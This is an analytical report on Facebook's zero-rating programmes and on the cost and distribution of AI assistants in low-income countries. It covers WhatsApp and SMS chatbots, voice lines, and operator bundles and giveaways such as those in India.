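Romanosky and Chetty found that regular users who had a choice opened the free apps even when they preferred others that cost data. These users also considered the free versions second-rate, because Facebook came without pictures or video. Other interview studies, reviewed in *Market, Testbed, Backroom* (Pei, Olgado and Crooks, 2021), suggest that the free apps had limited appeal. Some South Africans preferred to pay for full apps, and Ghanaians liked Free Basics less than other data promotions.

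Defenders reply that staying connected is valuable in itself. Research ICT Africa's *Much ado about nothing* (2016) argues that free access to popular, useful content is better than restricting access and could increase demand for the full internet. Facebook later paid for a telephone poll of 3,036 adults in Nigeria, Pakistan and Peru. According to Ipsos' *New survey explores key benefits of zero-rating* (2021), respondents had run out of data about three times in the previous two weeks, and 76% said staying connected between top-ups was a key benefit. They used zero-rated offers mainly to talk to friends and family (93%), but 68% also looked up health information and 53% looked for work.

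The sponsor had an interest in the result, and these percentages cover only people who were online and had heard of zero-rating. Ipsos also counted purchased data packs, which partly explains why it found many more users than A4AI did. The poll has no data on whether anyone moved to full access. Still, its main finding fits the independent interviews, in which people used free data on days when they had no paid data.

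A4AI also asked all its respondents which limit they would accept in return for free data. Only 18% chose unlimited use of a few sites or apps, which is how most zero-rating works. The other 82% chose the whole internet with a limit on either time or data. The question was hypothetical, and most respondents already paid for data, but the result weakens the argument that the only alternative to a few free sites is no access.

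### What the free versions left out

The free version limited what even willing users could do. In 2017 contributors to Global Voices, an international network of bloggers, tested Free Basics in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya, Mexico, Pakistan and the Philippines. The resulting report, *Free Basics in Real Life* (2017), concludes that the app did not meet the language needs of its intended users and offered an unbalanced selection of services. At least one listed service showed a warning about data charges as soon as a tester opened it.

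Nieman Lab's *What hath Facebook wrought?* (2017) includes Facebook's reply that the study had significant inaccuracies and relied on a small group in a handful of countries, while millions of people in more than 65 countries had benefited. Global Voices was checking which languages and sites the app contained, which a few careful testers can do, so the size of the group matters much less than it would in an estimate of user satisfaction. But such a test can't be used to estimate how many people put up with these gaps or bought data to get around them.

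Discover, the successor that let users open any website through Facebook's proxy, was supposed to remove the problem of selection. Facebook said in 2020 that Discover treated all websites equally. Pei and colleagues tested this in the Philippines in August 2020, when users got 10 megabytes of free data a day. They took the ten most popular sites on Discover and the most popular site in each of its 12 categories, which made 19 sites after removing duplicates. They then tried to use each site for its usual purpose.

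| Result on Discover | Sites |
|---|---|
| Worked | Department of Education, Facebook, Google, Healthline, Jehovah's Witnesses, Jobstreet, World Health Organization |
| Worked in part | Bank of the Philippine Islands, Instagram, Kissasian, SPIN.ph (sports news), Yahoo, YouTube |
| Did not work | Food Panda, Netflix, Roblox, Shopee, Twitter |

Wikipedia, the nineteenth site, worked almost as well as it did outside Discover. Sites that were mostly text generally worked well. Users could find a bank's opening hours but not make a payment, and could read the titles of YouTube videos but not watch the videos. On 11 of the 19 sites, grey boxes covered more than a third of the first screen.

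A need to save data is a weaker explanation for the missing pictures. Digital Empowerment Foundation's *How Facebook Discover replicated many of Free Basics’ mistakes* (2026), a reposted press article about the study, reports that Discover removed no images from Facebook, 4% from Instagram and more than 65% from sites such as YouTube and Shopee. Pei and colleagues attribute this partly to the operators, which had some say over images. The sample is small and comes from one country in one summer, but Facebook's own staff later reached a similar conclusion in an internal audit, finding that Discover was not working as the company had promised, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Promised Poor Countries Free Internet, But People Got Charged Anyway*.

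### Paying for free data

Users had reason to be unsure about what was free. Pei and colleagues note in their review that Romanosky and Chetty's participants were confused about this, and A4AI cites interviews in Ghana and India in which people did not understand or trust the billing.

A Wall Street Journal report from January 2022 showed that this distrust was reasonable. In the year to July 2021, estimated charges to people in free mode grew from about $1.3 million a month to $7.8 million a month, according to Facebook's internal documents. Videos caused about 83% of the charges. Facebook's software was supposed to remove videos from free mode or warn users that they cost money, but it often did neither. The problem affected about two dozen countries, and Pakistan had the largest total, at $1.9 million a month.

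Zafar Iqbal, a teacher in Pakistani Kashmir who earned about $175 a month, started tracking his data use after a friend noticed that his data was disappearing. Over four weeks, the supposedly free app used about 100 rupees' worth of data, out of the 500 to 600 rupees he spent on data each month.

Meta replied that the estimate did not come from operators' bills and that the total was a little over $3 million a month before adjusting for local purchasing power. It also said it had fixed most of the problem. The adjustment is a fair way to show what the money meant to users, but $3 million is closer to what they paid. Employees complained in the documents that the problem was easy to dismiss because operators gained from it.

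According to the same documents, Facebook let operators sell data plans inside the free apps, and in Nigeria this helped MTN offer more customers data on credit. An internal analysis credited the free app there with getting more people to pay for data. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who had run such programmes, said he would have been uncomfortable tempting poor people into debt. Purchases made this way would count as successful conversions to paid use, and so might data that a customer bought to replace a bundle lost through a fault in the free mode.

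### News and elections

Free access to Facebook could change what people learn even if they never use the rest of the internet. Hatte, Loper and Taylor studied this in 17 sub-Saharan African countries in *Connecting the Unconnected* (2024). They mapped the phone towers of operators with Free Basics deals to work out which areas had the service and when. They combined the map with interviews of 63,700 people from Afrobarometer, a regular opinion survey.

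Where Free Basics was unavailable, 21% of people got news from social media at least a few times a month. The researchers estimate that Free Basics raised this share to roughly 30% after three years (a 44% increase) and 43% after six (a 105% increase). They compared different places in the same country and year, adjusting for internet coverage, night-time light and personal characteristics. Operators with Free Basics deals tended to serve larger communities, so some of the difference may have existed before Free Basics arrived.

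That increase is in news seen on social media, so news organisations did not necessarily gain readers. CIMA, a news media research centre, found little evidence that zero-rating alone enlarges news audiences.

The election analysis had a stronger design because it followed the same constituencies over time, comparing the change in places that gained Free Basics with the change in places that did not yet have it. Women were no more likely to win in the first election after Free Basics arrived. In the second, about six years after it arrived, the chance that a woman won rose by 22 percentage points. That is a very large effect, given that women won only 11% of all the races in the data, but the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 42 points.

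Hatte and colleagues convert this into a persuasion rate, meant to show what share of the people who could have changed their behaviour did so:

(0.224 ÷ 1) × (0.66 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 16%

Here 0.224 is the rise in the chance of a woman winning, 0.66 is turnout, and 0.90 is the share of seats that women would not have won anyway. The 1 assumes that Free Basics reached everybody in a covered constituency. But the paper also estimates that Free Basics raised the share of people getting news from social media by only about 22 percentage points after six years. Replacing the 1 with 0.22 gives a persuasion rate of about 75%, which is hard to believe. A few votes can decide a seat, so many more women could win without many voters changing their minds. The direction of the result is more credible than the persuasion rate.

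A later version, *Connecting the Unconnected* (Hatte, Loper and Taylor, 2025), uses 8,814 races and again finds an effect only after one electoral cycle. The effect came from first-time candidates of established parties, depended on fair elections, and was larger where the press was less free. The researchers link it to users' online connections with people in more progressive places. If they are right, one free social network influenced politics without leading anyone to the wider web, and it did so by exposing users to new views, which critics of a closed service would not expect.

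### The missing comparison

No study here followed the same people from their first free session to the data they bought later. A4AI's respondents had to remember how they first came online, and its sample left out people who were still offline. Sayer cannot distinguish a household with Free Basics from one with a paid plan in the data. Hatte and colleagues know where the service was available, but not who used it.

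An operator could have settled much of the argument with a trial that gave some new customers the free sites, gave others a small daily allowance for the whole internet, and left a third group with ordinary prices. It could then have used its billing records to see who went on to buy data and which services they used. The trial would have needed enough of the poorest customers to test Mozilla's concern about Rwanda, because an average across all users could hide a small group that never left the free services.

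## Why AI assistants suit slow and costly connections

Facebook asked publishers to simplify their pages so that operators could afford to offer them free. A text answer from an AI assistant uses so little data that it costs almost nothing even at the full price of data. The best evidence comes from Sierra Leone, where Björkegren and colleagues compared a chatbot's answers to teachers' questions with the web pages Google listed for the same questions.

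### A chatbot for teachers

The chatbot, theTeacher.AI, appears in WhatsApp as a contact. When a teacher writes to it, the service adds instructions, forwards the message to an OpenAI model, and returns the reply. The instructions limit the chatbot to school matters and short, simple English. In *Are LLMs Useful in the Poorest Schools?*, a paper on the pilot, Choi, Garrod and colleagues (2023) explain that they chose WhatsApp because many teachers already knew it and it used little data. A website would have needed a steadier connection, and a new app would have required a download.

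The main study covers 469 teachers and head teachers, who sent 40,350 queries over 17 months between April 2023 and October 2024. All had attended a training session of one to several hours. The researchers left out 60 people who sent no query after the training day, so their figures on continued use cover only people who had come back at least once.

About 70% of these teachers used the chatbot in their first month, and about 25% in their seventeenth. The median teacher used it on roughly one day a month and sent three queries, while the busiest tenth sent at least 21. However, 40% of those surveyed said they had shared their phones so that colleagues could use it too.

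The teachers used web search even less than the chatbot. In the surveyed cohort, 25% searched the web at least monthly for help with teaching, while 53% used the chatbot at least once every 30 days on average. The teachers had just had training in the chatbot and none in web search, which probably widened the gap. But 65% said they preferred the chatbot partly because it worked better with their internet access.

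### How the answers compared with Google's results

In about 69% of their conversations, the teachers asked for facts or explanations, which a search engine should also be able to find. The researchers randomly sampled an eighth of the conversations and entered the first question from each into Google's Sierra Leonean site. They used an internet address in Freetown and a browser set up to imitate a cheap Android phone, then collected the top five results.

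Only 2.2% of those results had a Sierra Leonean web address. The researchers classed 86% as American, but this is an overestimate because they counted every .com address as American. Two of the most frequent sites, byjus.com and vedantu.com, belong to Indian education companies, and some Sierra Leonean publishers may also use .com addresses. Most of the local results came from the education ministry, and 92% of the ministry's documents were PDFs laid out for printing, some over a hundred pages long.

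To compare quality, the researchers recruited 25 teachers from around the world through the survey platform Prolific. Each teacher rated responses to ten questions from a pool of 100, without knowing where the responses came from. Two-thirds of the time the response was the chatbot's answer, and otherwise it was the main text of a search result picked at random from the top five.

| Blinded ratings | Chatbot compared with search result |
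|---|---|
| Relevance (1 to 5) | 1.23 points higher |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 1.12 points higher |
| Correct, knowledgeable content (1 to 5) | 0.6 points higher |
| Contains inaccurate information | 10% against 31% |

The last row is the most surprising, because chatbots are known for making things up. It rests on few ratings, with only about 70 for search results, because the researchers discarded the first four raters' replies to this question after its wording confused them. Some raters also marked a page as inaccurate because it did not answer the query, as when a query about "effect" led to a page about "affect". So the 31% is a poor estimate of how many web pages contain false statements.

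The test also put search at a disadvantage because the raters saw one result at random, while people who search choose among several. According to a language model's comparison of the texts, at least one of the top five results contained most of the main ideas in the chatbot's answer for 74% of questions. A teacher who picked the right page would usually have found similar material, but finding that page takes time and data.

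The researchers confirmed errors in at least three of the 100 chatbot answers. One answer stated that English has no two-letter words and then listed some. The answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model far weaker than those available in 2026. Its successor, GPT-4o mini, answered all three questions correctly. The accuracy figures therefore probably understate how well a current assistant would do on the same questions.

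These findings apply less well to other users and subjects. The teachers worked in English, the language in which models perform best, and could often recognise a bad answer about their own subject. The few with university degrees used the chatbot more than twice as much as the others, although the difference was not statistically significant. Two of the researchers own shares in the company that first built the chatbot. The Columbia University researchers, who did the analysis, declared no such interest.

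### What an answer costs

The average chatbot answer contained 0.80 kilobytes of text. The average search result, including its pictures, advertisements and code, took 2,499 kilobytes to load, about 3,100 times as much. For the query "The history of basketball", the chatbot sent less than 2 kilobytes, while one of the pages Google listed used 9.4 megabytes.

Björkegren and colleagues compute the two costs as follows:

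cost of a web page = price per gigabyte × size of the page

cost of an AI answer = price per gigabyte × size of the answer + cost of running the model

At $1.01 a gigabyte, a thousand web pages cost $2.41. A thousand AI answers cost $30.70 in 2022, $2.38 in 2023 and $0.30 in 2024, when they were 87% cheaper than the pages. That saving depends on the lower price of GPT-4o mini, which the service switched to later. Raters judged answers from the older model, which cost nearly the same as the web pages at its 2023 price.

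The totals also combine two separate bills. A teacher pays for data, and whoever runs the chatbot pays for the model. Data accounts for only $0.0008 of the $0.30, so a teacher pays $0.0008 for a thousand answers and $2.41 for a thousand pages, a much wider gap than 87%.

Subscriptions pass the cost of running the model on to users. Choi and colleagues calculated in 2023 that ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, would take 52% of average monthly income in Sierra Leone. Caribou's *Is compute the new airtime?* argues that people who already ration airtime and data may have to ration computing power too. Free assistants usually limit how much people can use them.

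### Why zero-rating saves so little, and checking costs so much

Suppose someone asks an assistant 20 questions a day for 30 days, or 600 in all. At Sierra Leone's data price:

600 answers × 0.80 KB = 480 KB, or about $0.0005

600 web pages × 2,499 KB = 1.43 GB, or about $1.44

If an operator zero-rated the assistant, this person would save a twentieth of a cent a month. If they opened one source to check each answer, they would spend about 3.4% of an average Sierra Leonean's monthly income and use over 40% of the data that the average mobile broadband subscription in a low-income country carries.

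By the choice rule given earlier for Free Basics, this user will open the source pages only if doing so is worth about $1.44 a month to them, whether or not the operator charges for the answers. Nearly all of that cost comes from the size of web pages, so a ban on zero-rating would not reduce it. Lighter pages would: if each source took 50 kilobytes, checking all 600 answers would cost about 3 cents.

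Few people would check every answer, and most ask far fewer questions than this heavy user. Checking one answer in ten would cost the heavy user about 14 cents a month. The median teacher in the study sent three queries a month and could have opened a page to check each answer for less than a cent in total. Price is a real obstacle to checking for people who rely on an assistant every day, or who have no data left.

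The researchers did not measure how often teachers checked an answer, so the effect of price on checking is an inference. Trust may be another reason for not checking, since 72% of the teachers surveyed said they chose the chatbot over search partly because they found it more trustworthy.

Zero-rating could still help someone whose data bundle has run out. Without a free assistant, they would have to buy at least the smallest bundle on sale, which could cost many times more than the data their questions use is worth.

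### Apps, voice and pictures

The researchers calculated the 0.80 kilobytes from the length of the answer's text alone, but measured the web pages by recording everything that crossed the network. The 0.80 kilobytes therefore leave out the data WhatsApp uses to encrypt messages, confirm delivery and keep a connection open. The page sizes may also be too low. When the researchers loaded 16 pages by hand, the pages used about five times as much data as the automatic method had recorded, because advertisements and trackers kept loading.

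The next table shows how the format changes the cost of 600 answers, again at $1.01 a gigabyte. Only the sizes for plain text and web pages come from the study. The others are assumptions: ten times as much data for an answer with app traffic, a minute of speech at 16 kilobits a second, a photo at the limit Facebook set for Free Basics, and a short, heavily compressed video.

| Format | Size of each | Data for 600 | Cost for 600 |
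|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 0.80 KB | 0.5 MB | $0.0005 |
| Text with app traffic | 8 KB | 5 MB | $0.005 |
| Spoken answer | 120 KB | 70 MB | $0.07 |
| Photo | 200 KB | 117 MB | $0.12 |
| Short video | 3,000 KB | 1.7 GB | $1.73 |
| Web page | 2,499 KB | 1.4 GB | $1.44 |

Even if the estimate of app traffic were far off, text would still be much cheaper than web pages. Speech and photos are still cheap, but an assistant that often replies with video loses the advantage. Zero-rating such an assistant would be worth more than a dollar a month to a heavy user, and it could steer people towards one assistant as it once steered them towards one social network.

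Many of the people developers most want to reach prefer formats that use more data than text. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) reports that WhatsApp helped farmers adopt AI advice, particularly younger and more digitally literate ones. But rural users responded more readily to pictures and video, and many first-time users struggled to type or record a question.

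Recent field studies also show that people can lack a usable connection even when an assistant's answers need little data. *Teacher Professional Development on WhatsApp and LLMs* (2026) describes a pilot in Cameroon in which teachers found a WhatsApp chatbot easy to learn, but poor connections and a shortage of data often interrupted them. In *Compressed professionalization in informal economies*, a study of young people using AI in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, an entrepreneur in Kinshasa said that the internet cost more than a day's earnings. A few text answers could not cost that much, so the entrepreneur was probably counting the whole data bundle, including other apps and heavier AI tools. Others in the study could not use AI when the electricity failed.

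### Text messages for phones without data

A basic phone can reach an assistant by SMS, the text messages that work over old 2G networks. In the Center for Global Development's *SMS Charges May Be Inhibiting the Use of AI* (2025), Björkegren estimates that 1.7 billion phones have no active internet service. Some people have several phone accounts, so he puts the number of people without access to AI at around one billion.

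SMS messages use spare network capacity and cost operators very little to carry, but operators charge companies high prices to send them in bulk. Björkegren collected the lowest prices he could find and weighted them by the number of phones without internet. The median was $5.33 per 100 messages, and prices ranged from $0.08 in Ghana to $44.75 in Pakistan. Because a message holds only 160 characters, the median price equals $380,616 per gigabyte, compared with about $6 for mobile data.

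Björkegren calculates that a company building an SMS assistant would spend 98% of the cost of each message on SMS charges, even with GPT-5, a frontier model at the time. The Center for Global Development's *AI at the EU–AU Summit* gives the underlying amounts per 100 interactions as $0.09 for running the model and $5.32 for SMS.

Those figures are for answers that fit in one message. An answer as long as the average one in Sierra Leone would need about six messages and cost 32 cents. At 20 questions a day, the service would pay about $192 a month for one user, or $32 if it kept every answer to one message. The user would normally pay separately to send the questions.

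Björkegren argues that operators' costs cannot explain these prices. Some governments cap what operators may charge one another for delivering messages, and the caps he could find averaged $0.06 per 100 messages. By that standard, the median markup could be as high as 9,000%. The estimate is rough because large customers may negotiate lower prices and the caps come from only some countries. But operators also charge small customers up to ten times as much as large ones in the same country, which is hard to explain by the cost of carrying a message.

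An operator can avoid this charge by running its own chatbot. Africell, which operates in Sierra Leone, The Gambia and other African countries, sells AfriGPT, a service that connects customers to ChatGPT by SMS. According to Levine's *Millions of People Are Using LLMs Who Have Never Googled Anything*, unlimited messages in Sierra Leone cost $0.03 a day or $0.44 a month. An independent company paying the median SMS price could send only eight messages for $0.44.

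AfriGPT brings an assistant to people who could not otherwise use one, but the operator chooses the model and sets a price that outside developers cannot match. Björkegren objects to such arrangements because a local developer might build something more useful, such as farming advice in a regional language. Entrepreneurs told him they had shelved services for farmers and pregnant women because of SMS prices. He wants regulators to question the prices that all developers pay, rather than let operators discount a few approved services.

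AfriGPT limits questions and answers to 160 characters each and does not remember earlier messages, so users have to explain the whole problem again to follow up. Levine, one of two Oxford researchers studying AfriGPT with Africell's cooperation, says many customers buy a single day of access every few months and use it heavily, which suggests that even 44 cents a month is too much for them.

The Oxford Internet Institute reports more than 6,000 interactions a day in Sierra Leone. The researchers plan to study whether people use AfriGPT instead of web search, then run randomised trials of its effects on learning and access to information. The "millions" in Levine's title refers to users of many such products across Africa and South Asia, but he gives no count to support it.

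SMS can work on a large scale for a narrower purpose. In Kenya, the health organisation Jacaranda Health began by texting appointment reminders to pregnant women, who wrote back with questions. NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026) reports that the questions grew from fewer than 100 a day to 15,000. Nurses used to answer them one by one. The service, PROMPTS, now uses AI to interpret and prioritise the questions and to identify women who may need immediate care. By November 2026, it had reached 4.4 million mothers in four African countries (Williams, 2026, *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*).

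### Voice lines

About one in three African adults cannot read and write well enough to use a text service. ICTworks adds that farmers with poor eyesight struggle with text messages even when they can read. A voice line avoids both problems and works on any phone.

Viamo, a social enterprise, runs toll-free information lines with mobile operators. *Voice-First Generative AI for Impact* (Deshpande, 2025), a GSMA case study, describes an assistant called Ask Viamo Anything that Viamo added to its line in Zambia. A customer of the operator MTN dials 667, selects the assistant from a menu and asks a question aloud. Software transcribes the question and sends it to ChatGPT, and a synthetic voice reads out the reply, on average three seconds after the question. The caller can ask a follow-up question.

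Between May 2023 and January 2025, about 36,000 people asked 614,000 questions, roughly 17 each. Women made up 59% of callers, although people report their own details and often share phones. In interviews, users said they valued being able to ask about health matters they would not raise with people they knew.

Viamo also reported that callers made 25 calls on average in the 20 weeks after the launch, up from five in the 20 weeks before. It had offered the pilot to customers who already called often, and the case study has no comparison group, so the increase may not apply to ordinary callers.

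Every MTN customer gets ten free calls to the line each month and pays a small charge for any others. Viamo pays MTN a fee and also pays for each question the assistant processes. It gets most of its income from aid agencies, governments and companies that want to reach its callers. This arrangement spares users the data charge, but someone has to keep funding the service as use grows.

Language currently limits voice lines more than price does. The Zambian pilot worked only in English, which about 2% of Zambians speak as their first language. According to the Center for Global Development, speech recognition gets fewer than 5% of words wrong in English and Spanish, but 30% to 50% in languages with less training data, such as Swahili. At the higher error rates, an assistant may misunderstand the caller's question and answer a different one.

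Developers are trying to close this gap. Viamo and MTN are testing a service in Rwanda that includes Kinyarwanda. AfricaNewsAnalysis' *The Nigerian startup offering access to AI over old feature phones* (2026) describes EqualyzAI's dial-in assistant, which answers in Nigerian languages and is mainly for businesses that take orders and bookings. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) announced a test of a toll-free line that answers rural health workers' questions about diagnosis and treatment.

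Government agencies approve the recorded messages on Viamo's Zambian line in advance, but they cannot pre-approve answers that a model writes during the call. Viamo filters out harmful or sensitive questions, and has since adopted tools that can restrict answers to material from its partners. Viamo's *CEO’s Annual Letter* presents the assistant as a replacement for searching the internet, for example on the pros and cons of vaccination. If an answer sounds wrong, a caller with a basic phone cannot check it on a web page, and can only ask the assistant again or find a person who knows.

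## How phone operators and messaging apps distribute AI assistants

Smartphone owners can get an AI assistant on special terms in four main ways. An operator can stop charging for the data the assistant uses, or give away a paid AI subscription with a phone plan. A phone maker can install the assistant before selling the phone. A messaging company can build its own assistant into its app, where a social bundle may already cover the data.

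| Arrangement | What the customer saves | What it favours | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-rated AI traffic | Data charges | Assistants on the operator's list | ChatGPT on O! in Kyrgyzstan |
| Subscription bundle | The subscription fee | One company's paid plan | Perplexity Pro on Airtel in India |
| Preinstalled assistant | The download | The app already on the phone | Perplexity on Motorola phones |
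| Assistant inside a messaging app | Data charges, if a bundle covers them | The app owner's assistant | Meta AI in WhatsApp |

### Zero-rated AI traffic

The Kyrgyz operator O! has not charged for data used by ChatGPT on any of its plans since 25 May 2023. In March 2026 its competitor Beeline Kyrgyzstan introduced a plan that zero-rates Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, so customers on that plan can switch between the three without paying for data. O! customers who prefer Gemini have to use their data allowance.

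A similar plan in Uzbekistan shows how little such an offer can be worth. UzDaily's *Beeline Uzbekistan Launches the First Tariff with Unlimited Internet for AI Services* (2025) describes bAIram, which costs 60,000 som (about $4.77) a month. It includes 60 gigabytes of general data, and traffic to ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity, DeepSeek and some other AI services does not count toward that allowance. Because the price also covers calls, television and unlimited Instagram and Facebook, each gigabyte of general data costs at most 8 cents. Zero-rating therefore saves the heavy user in the earlier example, who gets 600 text answers a month, about 0.04 cents a month.

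At that price, free data gives customers almost no reason to choose one text assistant over another. It matters more to customers who often generate images or video, or who have used up their 60 gigabytes. The operator probably gains more from advertising the offer than customers gain from using it. ChatGPT was the most downloaded app on Google Play in Uzbekistan when the plan launched, according to the announcement, and carrying text answers costs an operator very little.

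The operator still decides which assistants to include. Beeline Uzbekistan's terms for a related plan, bAIram Plus, list ten names. Five are Chinese assistants, including DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao. Another is LiveKit, whose software carries live voice and video for other companies' apps, so the operator may have wanted to cover spoken conversations. Gemini is not on the list. When Beeline launched bAIram, it said it would add more services, but it gave no criteria and no way for a developer to apply. Facebook, by contrast, published its admission rules for Free Basics, though they were demanding.

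Other operators favour a single assistant. Vodafone Türkiye ran a campaign with OpenAI that let customers use ChatGPT without consuming their data allowance. More than a million customers activated the package in the first month, according to Telecompaper's *Vodafone Turkiye tops 1 million ChatGPT package users in one month*. This figure does not measure how many people the offer brought to AI, because activating a free package takes little effort and many of these customers may have been using ChatGPT already.

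### Subscriptions given away in India

Data is cheap in India, so companies there have competed by giving away subscriptions. *With freebies, OpenAI, Google vie for Indian users and training data* (2025), a Reuters report in Khaleej Times, puts the price of data at 9.2 cents a gigabyte, about an eleventh of the price in Sierra Leone. At that price, the 21 gigabytes the average Indian user consumes each month cost about $1.93. ChatGPT Go, OpenAI's cheapest paid plan, cost $54 a year in India, or $4.50 a month, more than twice as much as the average user's data.

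In July 2025 the Indian operator Airtel began offering its 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity Pro, the paid version of an AI search service. The subscription normally costs $200 a year. Both prepaid and contract customers qualified. According to BusinessGhana's *Perplexity sees India as a shortcut in its race against OpenAI*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, no other Indian operator could offer the deal, and Perplexity had partnerships with more than 25 operators worldwide.

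Google followed in November with 18 free months of its Gemini AI Pro plan, worth $400, for the 500 million customers of Reliance Jio, India's largest operator. The same month, OpenAI made ChatGPT Go free for a year for everyone in India, whichever operator they used. OpenAI's offer was therefore a promotion rather than a subscription bundle, and Airtel and Jio customers could take it in addition to the free plan from their operator.

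None of these offers covered the cost of data, so whether India's ban on differential pricing applies to them is a separate legal question from whether it applies to zero-rated traffic.

OpenAI's India executive, Pragya Misra, said the free year was a way to make the company's tools more accessible. Five analysts who spoke to Reuters thought the companies giving away plans also wanted training data from people who mix languages and dialects, which existing data sets largely lack. For this reason, one user, a doctoral student in Hyderabad named Anees Hassan, had opted out of sharing his data. He had often reached the limits of the ordinary free version, and used the giveaway ChatGPT and Gemini plans for three hours a day.

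Perplexity also needed to become better known. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the digital policy publication MediaNama, said in an interview quoted by Scroll.in that Perplexity lacked "the distribution of a Meta AI on WhatsApp". He thought the Airtel deal would help it stay competitive and raise money, and noted that its valuation had risen since the offer began. If he was right, the deal would help Perplexity even if few Airtel customers ever paid for the service.

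### Subscriptions sold through operators

Bangladeshi operators instead sell access to many models at once. Tanner reports in *Robi Axiata and Grameenphone join Bangladesh's AI subscription race* that Grameenphone launched OneAI in September 2026, a day after its rival Robi launched Robi AI Space. OneAI offers eight models, including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, inside Grameenphone's own app. Packages start at 71 taka ($0.57) a month for students.

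Some phone operators let customers pay for AI services from their phone balance. Robi's chief executive, Ziad Shatara, said this removes an important barrier, because foreign AI companies require a credit card. Robi sells a single subscription and also lets customers buy AI tokens (units of use) with local data bundles. In the Philippines, the operator Smart sells packs of AI credits from 49 pesos and charges them to the customer's phone account, according to Telecompaper's *Smart, Avtica launch AI.Smart localized AI workspace with mobile account billing*.

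These services make it easier to compare models, since a customer who dislikes one answer can ask another model without a new subscription. But the operator decides which models to offer and what to charge, and a local developer it leaves out would have to find another way to collect small payments from people without cards.

### Preinstalled assistants

A phone maker can favour an assistant by preinstalling it, without changing any price. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, reports that Motorola agreed in April 2025 to preinstall Perplexity on millions of phones worldwide. Buyers of its new Razr and Edge 60 models also got three months of Perplexity Pro. These models are not meant for the poorest buyers, and Sacra does not say how many of the phones with Perplexity preinstalled went to low-income countries.

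Preinstallation could matter more where data is expensive, because text answers use so little data that the download may be the largest data cost of using an assistant. Assuming the app takes 100 megabytes, downloading it at Sierra Leone's data price costs about 10 cents. The same 10 cents would buy a heavy user about 20 months of text answers, including app traffic. A preinstalled app still uses data for updates, but this estimate suggests that preinstalling an assistant gives it a bigger price advantage over its rivals than zero-rating it would.

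### Assistants inside messaging apps

Many people already have a plan that covers WhatsApp, so Meta can offer them its assistant, Meta AI, without making a new agreement with their operator or asking them to download anything.

In *New "Yashin" Tariff*, Beeline Uzbekistan announced a plan that gives customers 50 gigabytes for general use and another 50 for Telegram, WhatsApp and Viber for 49,000 som a month. A customer who has used up the general allowance might still be able to ask Meta AI a question in WhatsApp, if Meta AI is available to them. The question and answer travel between the phone and Meta's servers, as other WhatsApp messages do, so an operator that recognises WhatsApp by its servers would probably deduct them from the messaging allowance. If the answer contains a link, however, the customer can't open it without more general data.

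The same plan could cover other assistants. Telegram lets outside developers run chatbots, so a customer could reach a rival assistant there on the same allowance. On WhatsApp, the choice of rival assistants depends on the terms Meta sets for them.

A plan like this does not prove that Meta AI is free of data charges in Uzbekistan. The announcement does not mention the assistant, and the messaging allowance is part of a paid plan with a limit. To compile a reliable list of countries where Meta AI in WhatsApp is free of data charges, a researcher would have to compare where Meta offers it with the terms of each operator's bundle, which may cover only some features. The researcher could test a bundle by using up the ordinary data on a SIM card, asking Meta AI for a text answer and then a picture, and seeing which arrived.

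Meta AI may be free to use in many countries, since social bundles are common and WhatsApp is popular. But a WhatsApp bundle does not necessarily make Meta AI free.

### What the Indian offers did to use

The best figures on the effect of these offers come from Sensor Tower, a market intelligence firm that estimates how many people use each app. BusinessGhana reports the firm's figures for the second quarter of 2025, just before the Airtel offer, and Khaleej Times reports those for the end of that year. *India’s AI boom pushes firms to trade near-term revenue for users* (2026), another TechCrunch repost, published on poweredbyai.app, gives the figures for January 2026.

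| Users in India | Monthly, Q2 2025 | Monthly, January 2026 | Daily, December 2025 | Monthly users who opened it daily, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19.8 million | 180 million | 73 million | 46% |
| Gemini | not given | 118 million | 17 million | 14% |
| Perplexity | 3.7 million | 19 million | not given | 20% |
| Meta AI | not given | 12 million | not given | not given |

Perplexity's monthly users grew about fivefold after the Airtel deal. ChatGPT's grew ninefold over the same period, although OpenAI had no operator deal of this kind and its free year began only in November. Perplexity was also growing quickly before the deal, with 640% more monthly users in the second quarter than a year earlier. Even if all 19 million of its users in January had been Airtel customers, they would have been only about 5% of the people who could claim the free plan.

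Reuters reported that India's share of Perplexity's daily users worldwide rose from 7% to more than a third. If the number of users elsewhere had stayed the same, the number in India would have had to grow almost sevenfold to produce this change. Perplexity's share of the Indian market was much smaller, and it did not become the leading assistant there.

ChatGPT had 73 million daily users in December 2025, 607% more than a year earlier, which implies about 10 million in December 2024. OpenAI's offer of a free year had been running for only about a month by December 2025, so it can explain only part of the increase. Growth in downloads of AI apps in India had peaked in September and October, before the offer began. Sensor Tower also attributes the growth to new apps, better models and a trend for AI-made images.

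The Jio offer had a small early effect. Gemini's daily users rose 15% in the first weeks, but that increase of about 2.2 million people is less than half a percent of Jio's customers. Some customers may have claimed the plan without using it, and others may not have heard of it yet.

These totals don't show how many people each offer persuaded. The Airtel deal would have allowed a good test, because customers of other operators could not get it. A researcher with Sensor Tower's data broken down by operator could have compared Perplexity's growth among Airtel customers with its growth among similar Jio customers. Without that comparison, the figures suggest only that giving a subscription to hundreds of millions of people can make a small assistant much bigger but does not make people abandon one they prefer.

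One reason is that India's free offers overlapped. An Airtel customer could open ChatGPT for the same data cost as Perplexity, and from November 2025 could get the paid versions of both for free. Users of Facebook's free version, by contrast, had to buy data to visit other sites.

### When the free terms ran out

In January 2026, before anyone's free year through Airtel had ended, Perplexity began to require a payment card for the offer under new global billing rules. Padmanabhan (2026) reports in *From ‘free for a year’ to card-on-file* that the change angered Airtel customers who had signed up without that condition. The requirement also excluded people without a card, who are common among prepaid customers in poorer countries.

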